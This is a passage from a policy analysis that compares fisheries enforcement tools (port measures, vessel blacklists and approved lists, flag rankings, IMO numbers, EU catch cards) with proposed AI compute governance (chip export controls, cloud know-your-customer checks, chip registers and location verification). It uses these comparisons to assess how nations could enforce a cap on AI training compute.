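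About a quarter of coastal States remain outside the Port State Measures Agreement, which weakens it because a vessel needs only one convenient port to land its catch. Parties to the agreement are also not bound by the rules of regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs) they have not joined, so they have some room to ignore those rules.

Ports earn money from visiting fleets, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The working group on port measures at the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) is trying to ensure that minimum inspection standards neither overburden small island States nor deter commercial fleets from their ports. That concern is fair for countries with few other sources of income, but it leads ports to compete for ships in the same way that ship registers do.

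Transfers at sea are harder to deal with. A vessel asking to enter port must declare them, but inspectors then have to trace the fish back to vessels they cannot examine. The agreement also exempts container ships that carry only fish already landed elsewhere, unless there are clear grounds for suspicion. An operator can therefore unload fish in a lax port, pack them in containers and ship them to a strict one. Only 56 per cent of parties told FAO that they had procedures to check whether fish in containers had been landed before.

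Inspection capacity varies widely. The agreement calls for each party to carry out enough inspections to achieve the agreement's objective, but gives no number. In the FAO survey, the share of foreign vessels inspected ranged from 12 per cent in Europe to 93 per cent in the South-West Pacific. A low rate can still work if inspectors choose vessels well, but only 57 per cent of parties had set a minimum.

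### Chip sales as port calls

A developer that has moved to a non-party to escape a compute cap also has to buy or rent chips from member countries, and their governments can refuse to allow the sale or rental.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on exporting nuclear material to States that do not accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier training and monitor States' compliance. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to States that complied. A State that lost access could regain it by complying.

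Belfield has relocation explicitly in mind. He expects that States with strict rules would not tolerate an insecure "compute haven", the AI counterpart of a tax haven, and asks why they would sell it the chips to undercut them. He would build the system in stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records every transfer. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
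2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Members withhold chips from States that stay outside the agency.

Chips are in one way a much better point of control than ports. A fishing captain refused by one port can choose among hundreds of others, but many steps in making advanced chips depend on just one to three companies, most of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield compares this with nuclear equipment, where each controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

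The main gap is China, which Belfield thought more likely to stay outside his proposed agency than to join it. In 2024 he described an independent Chinese supply of advanced chips as years or even decades away, but DeepSeek has since turned to Huawei chips to train its next flagship model. If China stayed outside and began exporting such chips in quantity, it could become the port of convenience for every developer the members had refused.

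Belfield acknowledges that refusing to sell chips also encourages smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less computation. States that could not buy chips might see the scheme as an unfair division of the world, which is how critics see the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent any limit on their access.

The MIRI draft addresses the China problem by making China a founding member. It also follows chips much further than the point of sale. Scher and colleagues set out controls that resemble the stages of a port call:

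| Port measure for fishing vessels | Closest measure in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Advance request to enter port | At least 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips |
| Check before entry | Approval of each transfer by the treaty's technical body |
| Refusal of entry | Presumption that members will not sell chips to non-parties |
| Inspection of the catch | Continuous on-site checks of how large clusters use their chips |
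| Refusal of fuel and repairs | Switching off chips when inspectors cannot verify their use |
| Record of the vessel's identity | A register of clusters, with serial numbers where available, updated every 90 days |

Under the draft, sales of chips between members would normally go ahead. Sales of the machines that make chips, even to another member, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a State might join, build a chip industry and then leave. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that owners could not write off working chips and sell them abroad.

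This is much stricter than the rule for merchant ships. A tanker from a non-party may enter Rotterdam if it meets the common standard, but a non-party could not ordinarily buy chips from the members even if it promised to respect the cap. This is because Dutch inspectors can check the tanker on every visit, while nobody acting under the treaty could insist on inspecting a data centre in a non-party after the sale.

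### American export rules

The United States already controls who may buy advanced chips. It has required licences for exports to China since October 2022, and a year later it extended the requirement to several dozen other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so Taiwan's factories cannot supply those chips to the same buyers without a licence.

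In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and published a rule that would have limited how many chips most countries could import, though governments that accepted American security conditions could have qualified for more. The rule was the closest any government had come to Belfield's scheme, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, shortly before companies would have had to comply. In January 2026 the administration also began to review, case by case, applications for licences to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip.

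The November 2026 interim rule on remote access extends control from the sale of chips to their use. Even a data centre in Malaysia now needs an American licence to serve large Chinese customers.

These measures show that a supplier State can influence what happens in a third country's data centres. They don't show how well it could enforce a compute cap, because they depend on who the customer is and don't limit the size of an American company's training run. The equivalent at sea would be a port that turned away one country's fleet and served all others, however much they had caught. Policy changes since 2025 also suggest that a supplier State can become less willing to maintain restrictions when it has chips to sell.

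### Cloud providers as harbour masters

Renting chips is more like a port call than buying them is, because the customer must keep using the provider's building, electricity and network for as long as the training run lasts. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) stress that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government that has allowed a chip to leave the country can neither take it back nor control its use.

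Egan and Heim base their scheme on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to verify who their customers are. Cloud providers would check the identity of customers who used more than a certain amount of computation, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. Providers already track chip-hours for billing and can convert them into FLOP.

At the earlier figure of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for an H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, and a run of 5 × 10^26 takes nearly 350 million. A provider could hardly overlook the larger run. The smaller one would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is a sizable order but might not stand out.

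The bill does not show what the chips were doing, because running a popular chatbot for a month can take as many chip-hours as training a model. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that, without reading the customer's code or data, providers could probably use technical data they largely have already to distinguish large-scale training from ordinary use of a finished model and to estimate the computation involved. Providers could not confirm what data the customer had trained on or whether it had carried out a particular safety test.

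Heim and colleagues would give providers four tasks: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. They started from the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but their technical argument does not depend on it.

A developer could try to avoid detection by dividing a run among several providers, much as a fishing operator splits an illegal catch between ports, or by renting through front companies. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. Splitting a run makes training less efficient, because chips in different data centres exchange data more slowly than chips in the same building. Front companies are probably the greater danger, because they conceal the customer without splitting the run.

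Many of the largest developers own their data centres or work closely with a company that does. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these internal arrangements, so that a company could not avoid them by supplying its own computing power. But a company checking its own training runs resembles a fishing company inspecting its own catch, so a government would need its own inspectors in these cases.

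Customer checks can be avoided by moving to a place with laxer rules, just as port inspections can. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work may migrate to places with weaker oversight unless many countries adopt the checks. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services for a related reason. They feared that American providers would lose business while Chinese companies built their own capacity or found other suppliers.

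The MIRI draft's treatment of customers from non-parties is close to the merchant-shipping rule. They could rent chips inside member States, but Scher and colleagues note that the treaty's inspectors would monitor those chips for violations of the cap like any others. A developer based outside the treaty would therefore gain nothing by training in a member's data centre. The draft's commentary leaves open the stricter option of barring non-parties from renting at all.

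### A chip does not come back to port

A fishing vessel has to return to port, or meet a ship that will, every time it fills its hold, whereas a chip can work for years after delivery without returning to its maker. Refusing to sell more chips to a non-party therefore doesn't stop it from using the ones it already has. MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join its proposed treaty, and counts on any chips left outside the treaty to break down or become obsolete.

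Belfield makes the related argument that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations soon overtake them and a company that cannot buy the new ones falls behind. That is true in a race, but under a compute cap the members would have stopped racing, and an old chip would remain as useful for exceeding the cap as on the day it arrived.

Suppose a non-party has 1,000 H100s and 10 per cent of them fail each year without replacement. After five years it would have about 590 left. They would need 49 days for a run of 10^24 FLOP, compared with 29 days for the original thousand.

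Better training methods could more than make up for the loss. In this example, an improvement of just over 11 per cent a year would offset the chip failures. If methods kept improving threefold each year, as they have in the past, the 590 surviving chips could produce a model that would take about 143,000 H100s to train in the same time with today's methods. Progress would probably be slower in an isolated country, but the example suggests that chip failures will not keep a low cap in place unless the ban on research into new methods also works.

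The position is better for a high cap. A non-party that wanted 100,000 chips for a frontier run would usually have to buy most of them after the treaty began, and it would need replacements and newer models to stay competitive. Data centre companies that plan to expand will also need more chips. The chips already in Malaysia will stay there whatever Washington decides, but owners who hope to buy the next generation have a strong reason to obey US rental rules, just as fishing operators who need to return to port have a reason to obey the port state's rules.

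Another difference is that a fisheries inspector sees the vessel after it has fished and can open the hold, while a chip seller has to decide whether to sell before any training has taken place, relying on the buyer's promises. The buyer may resell the chips, or begin with permitted work and switch to a forbidden run later. Continuous monitoring would solve this problem in member States, but a non-party can keep the inspectors out.

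Ships have to return to port, and engineers might eventually build a similar dependence into chips. A chip could contain a lock that needed a new digital permit every few months, which a government could refuse to issue if the owner broke the rules. Belfield's third stage includes remote enforcement of this general kind, and the MIRI draft lists remote deactivation among its possible tools. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that robust controls on chips would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since it was published.

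Buyers may not accept such locks either. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chips, which the company denied installing. A State that meant to host developers fleeing a cap would have even more reason to avoid chips that another government could switch off. It could also do so for some time, because millions of chips without such locks are already in use.

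## Blacklists and lists of approved vessels

Governments usually use lists to specify which vessels port officials should turn away and which customers exporters should refuse to supply with chips. How well a list works depends largely on what it names and on how officials and exporters treat anyone it leaves out.

### What a list names and what it assumes

A list can name a vessel, a company or a State. With a blacklist, anyone not listed can trade, so a government has to find each offender and make a case against it. With an approved list, operators have to apply and show that they qualify before they can trade.

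The examples below include two lists from the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which is an RFMO, and the US Commerce Department's Entity List, a blacklist of mostly foreign companies.

| What the list names | Everyone may trade unless listed | Nobody may trade unless listed |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel | ICCAT's list of IUU vessels | ICCAT's record of authorised vessels |
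| Company | The Entity List | An American scheme of 2024 for approving foreign data centres to receive chips |
| State | The EU's list of non-cooperating fishing countries | The proposed certification of whole jurisdictions for AI |

The choice between a blacklist and an approved list matters most where offenders can easily change identity. A new company with a clean name can trade at once under a blacklist, but under an approved list it has to wait until someone has checked it.

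### How a vessel gets onto a blacklist, and off it

Suppose a patrol aircraft photographs the tuna vessel from the eleventh State fishing in the Atlantic. ICCAT (2023), the commission's rule on IUU vessels, sets out what happens next:

1. At least 70 days before the annual meeting, a member submits its evidence, which must concern the last three years. The grounds include fishing without being on the approved list, fishing under the flag of a State that has no quota, misreporting catches, and refuelling a vessel that is already on the blacklist.
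2. The secretariat informs the flag State and asks it to warn the owner. A flag State that belongs to ICCAT or formally cooperates with it has 60 days to investigate and report.
3. The secretariat circulates a draft list at least 55 days before the meeting. Flag States, including non-members, can send evidence in the vessel's defence.
4. A working group reviews the draft, and the commission adopts the final list.

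Members must then keep the vessel out of their ports, except in an emergency or for an inspection, and refuse it fuel and supplies. They must ban imports of its tuna and forbid their own ships to help it. They must also refuse it their flag, unless it has a new owner with no ties to the old one or they conclude that it will not fish illegally. The eleventh State receives only a request to act, which it may ignore.

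A vessel can come off the list in three ways. The flag State can show that the vessel did not commit the offence. It can instead show that it has punished the owner adequately and now controls the vessel. Or a new owner can prove that the previous owner has no remaining interest in the vessel and that the new owner has not taken part in IUU fishing. This last route can be abused through sham sales, as can the similar exception in FAO's Compliance Agreement.

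A vessel that one RFMO has blacklisted could move to another ocean, so many RFMOs copy each other's lists. ICCAT automatically adds vessels from other RFMOs' lists unless a member objects within 30 days on specified grounds, such as insufficient evidence. It also removes a vessel when the original RFMO does, as it did with the *El Shaddai* in March 2025 after a change to the Antarctic commission's list (ICCAT, 2025). The IOTC, the tuna commission for the Indian Ocean, instead lets its members consider each vessel case by case. The campaign group Oceana points out that some RFMOs do not copy the others' lists, so a blacklisted vessel may keep fishing in their areas.

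### Why the Atlantic tuna commission added an approved list

ICCAT first used a blacklist, which named 345 vessels around 2000. The Japanese fisheries official Masayuki Komatsu urged all States, including those outside the tuna commissions, to help monitor the vessels because their registration might change.

Vessels could easily evade the blacklist. In a resolution on tuna longliners, ICCAT (2001) acknowledged that they often changed names and flags to escape sanctions. The commission compiled its list partly from past trade data, so a name could be out of date by the time an official looked for it. Members also believed that operators were passing off a significant amount of illegal catch as that of licensed vessels. ICCAT still considered the blacklist useful but said it should not be the only tool.

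In 2002 the commission therefore created a record of authorised vessels longer than 24 metres, and in 2009 it lowered the limit to 20 metres. Under the current rule, ICCAT (2025), an unlisted large vessel may not fish for tuna in the area, keep it on board, transfer it or land it. For species that need a statistical document to enter a member's market, governments may validate the document only for vessels on the record. Renaming an unlisted vessel no longer helps, because the new name is not on the record either.

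The record also makes it easier to blacklist a vessel. Fishing for tuna without being on the record is itself a ground for listing, so inspectors no longer have to establish how much a large vessel caught or what its flag State allowed. The Mediterranean fisheries commission's list, GFCM (2025), describes some vessels as over 24 metres long, absent from ICCAT's record and seen fishing in a closed season.

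The record's weak point is that governments decide which vessels go on it. They submit the names, and the secretariat enters them. ICCAT (2002) shows that members believed about a hundred large longliners were still fishing illegally, and feared from the start that these vessels would get onto the new record before it took effect. They told the secretariat to compare the first record with an earlier list and identify every new vessel, so that a committee could look for offenders among them.

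The number of vessels fell from 345 to about a hundred before the approved list existed, so the fall is not evidence that the list worked. In those years Japan and Taiwan, whose companies had built or owned many of the vessels, were scrapping some and bringing others under Taiwan's control.

### How European ports rank flags

The maritime authorities in the Paris Memorandum sort flags, rather than individual ships, into white, grey and black lists by how often inspectors detained ships flying each flag over three years. According to Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* (2026), the ranking feeds into each ship's risk profile. A black-listed flag does not bar a ship from port.

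A simple detention rate would be unfair to small fleets, where one bad ship can change the percentage a great deal. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets out a statistical test instead. A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

Here N is the number of inspections, p is the yardstick detention rate of 7 per cent, and z is 1.645, which corresponds to 95 per cent certainty. N × p is the number of detentions a flag would have at that rate. The rest of the formula is an allowance for chance. To get onto the white list, a flag must have fewer detentions than N × p minus the same allowance. The test applies only to flags with at least 30 inspections.

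Cameroon ranks last in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Inspectors examined ships under its flag 138 times from 2023 to 2025 and detained them 44 times.

- At the yardstick rate, the expected number of detentions is 138 × 0.07 = 9.66.
- The square root of 9.66 × 0.93 is about 3.00, and 1.645 times that is 4.93.
- The limit is therefore 9.66 + 0.5 + 4.93 = 15.09, or 15 detentions.

Cameroon had almost three times as many. To measure how far a flag is over the limit, the authorities raise the yardstick in steps of three percentage points and repeat the test. Cameroon fails at 25 per cent but passes at 28 per cent. This gives it an "excess factor" of 7.14, and anything above 4 counts as very high risk.

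Because the lists allow for luck, a flag with a higher detention rate can get a better label. India had one detention in 45 inspections, or 2.2 per cent, but is on the grey list because the sample is too small to prove that its ships are good. Panama is on the white list, the best category, with 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections, or 5.9 per cent, although the rate across all 69 ranked flags is about 3.9 per cent.

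The ranking does identify a small group of poor flags. The ten on the black list, which include Comoros, Togo and Belize, account for about 5 per cent of inspections but 20 per cent of detentions. The big open registries of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are on the white list.

### What ships do after an inspection or a listing

A ranking of flags gives the owner of a bad ship a reason to choose a better-ranked flag. *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) tested whether owners do this, using six years of inspection data on 7,500 vessels. The study looked at changes of flag and classification society, since inspectors consider both when they select ships. Its statistical model, a bivariate probit, estimates two yes-or-no outcomes together and allows for unobserved causes that affect both.

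Ships in relatively bad condition and ships that had changed before were more likely to change flag and classification society. This fits the idea that owners try to avoid inspections but does not prove it, because a worn-out ship is also more likely to be sold, and the buyer may prefer another flag for tax or crewing reasons.

Changes of flag after sanctions are easier to interpret because each sanction has a date. Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping hits unprecedented levels among sanctioned fleet* (2025) covers cargo-carrying ships, most of them connected with Russian or Iranian trade. Of 218 ships sanctioned in the first part of 2025, 78 had already changed flag, on average 45 days after being sanctioned, compared with 85 days for ships sanctioned in 2024. The tanker *Sooraj* was using Gabon's flag when Britain sanctioned it on 24 February 2025. It was transmitting a Panamanian identity number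 by 14 March and one from Djibouti by 7 April.

The drop from 85 to 45 days exaggerates the change, because ships sanctioned in 2025 that take longer to change flag had not yet had time to do so. A fairer comparison is the share of ships that changed flag within three months of being sanctioned, which was about 45 per cent for those sanctioned in 2024 and 6 per cent for those sanctioned in 2018.

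Some of these moves show that sanctions can make owners lose a respectable flag, though their ships may still trade. Panama began expelling sanctioned ships in October 2024, and 73 have since changed flag. Many went to fraudulent registries, and others kept using Panama's identity without permission.

Fisheries blacklists change much more slowly. ICCAT's provisional list for 2025 had 165 vessels, and 155 of the entries were unchanged or had only a minor change. The Western and Central Pacific commission kept its previous year's list for 2025. It asked other RFMOs about the listed vessels and learned nothing new (WCPFC, 2025). In the eastern Pacific, the provisional list in IATTC's *IUU Vessel List 2026-2027* is identical to the current one, because no member asked for a change.

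A vessel that stays listed for years may still be fishing, or it may be rusting in a harbour. While governments were negotiating FAO's port agreement, the Pew Environment Group searched five years of movement data for 176 listed vessels and found only 55 of them in any source, according to the trade paper IntraFish. IntraFish also reports Pew's conclusion that most blacklisted ships continued to operate. Those numbers are not enough to support that conclusion, because although the other 121 could have been fishing undetected, some may already have been scrapped.

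Removals are just as hard to interpret. According to the Combined IUU List, a website that combines the RFMOs' lists, vessels often come off because they have sunk, been scrapped or changed owner, so the site keeps removed vessels on record. *Are RFMO IUU Vessel Lists Useful?* adds that the complicated procedure lets only a few vessels on or off each year, so the lists greatly understate illegal fishing. It still calls them valuable as a public record of the "worst of the worst".

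### A number that survives a change of flag

A blacklist is of little use if an inspector cannot tell whether a vessel in port is on it. Pew Environment Group's *Port State Performance Report* (2010) found that RFMOs had recorded no IMO number for 60 per cent of listed vessels. Those entries relied on details such as the name, radio call sign and flag, all of which an owner can change.

An IMO number is a seven-digit number assigned to a ship's hull. It stays the same when the ship changes its name, owner or flag, and nobody reuses it after the ship is scrapped. The last digit helps detect copying errors. It must match the last digit of the sum obtained by multiplying the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and adding the results. For 7236634, the sum is 124, so the last digit must be 4.

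That number belongs to the *Antony*, a vessel on the blacklist of the Southern Indian Ocean Fisheries Agreement (SIOFA). SIOFA (2024) lists its earlier names as *Urgora*, *Atlantic Oji Maru No. 33* and *Oji Maru No. 33*, and its past flags as Venezuela, Honduras, Panama, Belize and Indonesia. Its present flag is unknown. Without the number, an official would have little chance of knowing that these names all refer to the same ship.

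Larger merchant ships have needed IMO numbers since 1996, but fishing vessels were exempt. The IMO opened the scheme to larger fishing vessels in 2013. In 2017 it extended eligibility to vessels as short as 12 metres that have inboard engines and permission to fish beyond their own State's waters. ICCAT now requires an IMO number for vessels on its approved list, except those that cannot get one and wooden vessels that stay off the high seas.

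FAO's Global Record applies the same idea worldwide. It is an online database of fishing, refrigerated cargo and supply vessels that uses the IMO number to link each vessel to its history. But participation is voluntary, and States that sell their flags to illegal operators have the least reason to send data.

Even when everyone uses the number, it identifies the hull and not the beneficial owner, who can buy another vessel. A crew can also transmit a false number, and some tankers carrying sanctioned oil have used the numbers of scrapped ships. Someone tracking a ship remotely can't check the number against the marks on the hull and the ship's structure, as an inspector on board can.

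### Companies and States on a list for AI

American exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to a company on the Entity List, and the government often refuses to grant one. The list is weaker than a list of vessels because it names companies. An owner can set up a new company for a few hundred dollars, but replacing a blacklisted trawler means buying another trawler.

Listing a company may achieve little, as with the server maker Sugon, which the United States listed in 2019. The New York Times reported in 2024 that former Sugon executives had then set up Nettrix, which had become one of China's largest makers of AI servers. The United States did not add Nettrix to the list until March 2025.

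A listed company can also obtain goods through an unlisted one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, but in 2024 analysts found a processor made by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI chips. TSMC had made a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese company that denied doing any business with Huawei. The United States added Sophgo to the list in January 2025. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that more than two million processors had reached Huawei this way.

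In September 2025 the Commerce Department tried to close part of this gap by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. That November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Even when in force, an ownership rule would not cover a company that former employees of a listed company had founded with other people's money.

An approved list would suit large chip sales better. A successor like Nettrix would have no access until officials had examined its owners, and so few buyers order 10,000 advanced chips that officials could examine each one. The check would need a size threshold, like ICCAT's 20 metres, and a buyer could split its orders to stay below the threshold. That would be a serious weakness under a low cap but a minor one under a cap near the frontier.

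Listing a State avoids the problem of replacement companies. American chip export rules cover China as a whole, so they apply to a new Chinese company even if it has never been listed. To escape the rules, the company has to find another country, as ByteDance did in Malaysia, and few countries can host a large training run. But such a list also punishes hospitals, universities and companies that have no intention of breaking a cap. A government may hesitate to list an important ally or customer for that reason.

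A graded ranking like the Paris one would be less drastic, but its statistical test suits frequent events. In the latest tables, Tunisia stays off the black list with five detentions in 31 inspections. A State that hosted 31 large training runs and let five of them break the cap would pass the same test. Members of a strict compute treaty could not wait for statistical proof. They would have to judge a host State before the first violation, by its laws and the access it gives inspectors.

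### Registers of chips

The closest equivalent to the IMO number would be a permanent identity for each chip, since a chip, like a hull, stays the same when a new company buys it. The identity would be linked to a register of where the chip is and who holds it. Belfield's proposal and the MIRI draft both include such a register.

A printed serial number is not enough to identify a chip, because labels can be replaced. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Its workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. An electronic identity is much harder to fake. Each H100 contains a secret key, fixed at the factory, that lets it prove to a remote computer that it is genuine and which chip it is.

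The same key could help to check where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. The round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The owner can also disconnect the chip, much as a fishing crew switches off its AIS. The register would then show that the chip had gone missing, but not where it went.

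By 2026 parts of such a system existed, but there was no international register. Nvidia developed location software in late 2025 that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that export controls depend on detecting diversion through third countries but do not themselves provide a way to detect it.

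To show whether it is breaking a compute cap, a chip would have to keep a reliable count of its own operations, because its location does not reveal this. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the weakest option against a dishonest owner. A stronger design would enclose the AI chip and a separate monitoring processor in tamper-proof housing, though nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. The same study cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such metering and another four years to deploy it widely.

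Every chip sold during those years would lack the new counter. Members could still enter older chips in a register by serial number and factory key, starting with the large clusters that inspectors can visit. Chips already in a non-party country would stay off the register unless its government agreed to report them, which is also the main gap in FAO's Global Record.

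## Market-access conditions

A developer in a country that has not joined a treaty capping compute may already have its chips and never register them. It still needs customers to earn money from its model, though, and the treaty's members can refuse to buy. Importing countries have refused fish in this way since the 1990s, and this changed the behaviour of flag States that had not joined the relevant fishing treaty.

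### The bans on Atlantic bluefin

Japan imported about 90 per cent of the world's bluefin tuna harvest in the 1990s, according to NOAA (1997), the US fisheries agency. Because Japan was a member of ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, the commission could close most of the market without needing a non-member's cooperation. The United States also joined the bans, although it was importing no Atlantic bluefin from the three countries concerned.

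In 1994 ICCAT adopted an action plan for bluefin tuna that let members name a State whose vessels were undermining the catch limits, ask it to act and, if it did not, stop buying its bluefin. Every import had to come with a statistical document, so members could add up how much a non-member was exporting. ICCAT used these documents, along with catch data and vessel sightings, to name Panama, Honduras and Belize in 1995. According to ICCAT (1996), vessels from Belize and Honduras had appeared in the Mediterranean during the closed season, when the tuna were spawning.

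| | Belize | Honduras | Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response by late 1996 | None | A limited reply but no action | A resolution to control its vessels, but exports to Japan continued |
| Start of bluefin ban | 4 August 1997 | 4 August 1997 | 1 January 1998 |
| Further bans | Swordfish and bigeye tuna | Swordfish; ICCAT postponed a bigeye ban | None |
| What the State did | Struck off many vessels, passed a new law and began monitoring its fleet | Sharply cut its tuna fleet and joined ICCAT | Stopped registering bluefin vessels for the area and joined ICCAT |
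| End of bluefin ban | Due on 1 January 2004 | Decision in 2001 | Decision in 1999 |

The ban on Panama was to start about five months after the others, and ICCAT offered to drop it if Panama reformed in time, probably because Panama had already passed a resolution to control its vessels. Panama later told ICCAT that it had registered no new bluefin vessels for the area since November 1997, a few weeks before the ban was to start. It also stopped validating the statistical documents, so its vessels could no longer legally sell bluefin to ICCAT's members. Panama joined the commission in December 1998 and cut its register to 85 vessels with an international fishing licence. The members lifted the ban while they still had evidence that some Panamanian vessels might be breaking the rules (ICCAT 1999).

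Honduras joined next, probably in 2001. ICCAT (2001) gives the date as 30 January 2000, but NOAA (2000) still called Honduras a non-member that November. Belize took longest, becoming a member in 2005. ICCAT (2002) had welcomed its reforms but would lift the bans only if Belize completed the reforms the following year.

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argues in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience* (2005) that years of trying to persuade flag States to join fisheries agreements had achieved little, and that refusing to buy their fish had much more effect. Some flag States joined, and others restrained their vessels without joining. Even where the flag State did nothing, its vessels might no longer find buyers for their catch.

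The sequence of events supports her, since all three States had ignored or resisted ICCAT's requests for years and changed course after it threatened or imposed a ban. But three countries are a small sample, and membership had other benefits, including a claim to a share of the quota. It is also unclear why the governments minded so much, since the vessels' owners were mostly foreign and bore most of the loss. They may have minded because a flag with no access to Japan is worth little to a tuna company, so the State would have lost its customers anyway.

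### Where the vessels went

If one flag was banned, owners could switch to another. *The Changing Nature of High Seas Fishing* (Gianni and Simpson, 2005) used the Lloyd's Register of Ships to count fishing vessels at least 24 metres long on 14 open registers.

| Register | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belize | 402 | 443 | 261 | 241 |
| Honduras | 394 | 289 | 432 | 416 |
| Panama | 213 | 187 | 194 | 222 |
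| Bolivia, Cambodia, Georgia and Vanuatu together | 73 | 112 | 143 | 170 |
| All 14 registers | 1,368 | 1,309 | 1,277 | 1,267 |

Belize lost 40 per cent of its vessels, while four smaller registers, including that of landlocked Bolivia, more than doubled their combined total. The 14 registers together shrank by only 7 per cent, and the number of vessels whose flag Lloyd's listed as unknown rose from 1,104 to 1,656. Some of these vessels had probably sunk or been scrapped, but others were flying flags of convenience.

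The Honduran figures fit DeSombre's argument especially poorly. The register shrank by 105 vessels while the bans were in force and grew by 143 in the two years around when they were lifted. The count includes every kind of large fishing vessel, so the vessels that joined may not have fished for tuna, and Gianni and Simpson did not track individual vessels from one flag to the next. ICCAT nevertheless saw evidence that many owners had reflagged to escape its trade bans.

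As vessels changed flags, ICCAT extended its import bans to more States. In 2000 it agreed to ban bigeye tuna from Cambodia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Equatorial Guinea, the last of which was an ICCAT member. It later acted against Bolivia and Georgia. But the first ban came nearly two years after ICCAT named Belize and Honduras, and an owner can change a vessel's flag in a day. This delay is one reason ICCAT began to list individual vessels as well as States.

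In *Trade Restrictions and RFMO Membership*, a set of slides for a tuna workshop, DeSombre calls trade restrictions imperfect because there is "always another flag, market". Another market is the bigger problem, because it would make the bans pointless, while a new flag helps an owner only until importers ban that one too. Bluefin was unusual in having a single dominant buyer, which took part in the ban.

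### Catch certificates and cards

The European Union, one of the world's largest seafood markets, sets its own rules for imports from any ocean. The rules took effect on 1 January 2010 and apply to both shipments and States.

Each shipment of sea-caught fish entering the EU needs a catch certificate. The exporter enters the vessel, the species, the weight and the place and dates of the catch, and the vessel's flag State confirms that the catch was legal. The importer sends the certificate to the authorities of the EU country where the fish will arrive. If a factory in another country has processed the fish, its operator adds a statement linking the product to the original catch. The importing country's officials can ask the flag State to verify the details and can refuse the shipment.

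For years this system ran on paper, and an importer could present copies of one certificate in several EU countries to cover more fish than the vessel had caught. The EU has built a shared database, CATCH, in which officials can compare certificates. EU importers and authorities have had to use it since 10 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Illegal fishing*. That should make a certificate harder to use twice, but a flag State that is willing to lie can still certify false information.

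The EU therefore also judges the flag States. If a government fails to control its fleet, the Commission issues a formal warning, known as a yellow card, and begins talks. If the talks fail, the country gets a red card and the EU bans fish caught by its vessels. At the start of 2025, eight countries had yellow cards: Ecuador, Ghana, Liberia, Panama, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal, Sierra Leone and Vietnam. Five had red cards: Cambodia, Cameroon, Comoros, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago.

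Cameroon received its yellow card in 2021. The Commission objected that the country had registered several fishing vessels, some of them accused of illegal fishing, without showing that it could monitor them, the American broadcaster KTVZ reported. Cameroon kept registering vessels that fished far from its waters, and it received a red card in January 2023. A ban on fish puts little pressure on a register that also flags other kinds of ships. Comoros has had a red card since 2017, but sanctioned oil tankers, which the ban doesn't affect, still joined its register in the following years.

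Panama has much more to lose, because seafood is its second most important food export to the EU, after bananas. About nine tenths of that seafood is tuna. The Commission gave Panama a yellow card in 2012, withdrew it in 2014 after reforms, and issued another in December 2019 that was still in place more than five years later. A yellow card does not restrict trade, so a country can keep selling to the EU for as long as the Commission prefers talks to a ban.

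### What the cards achieved, and for whom

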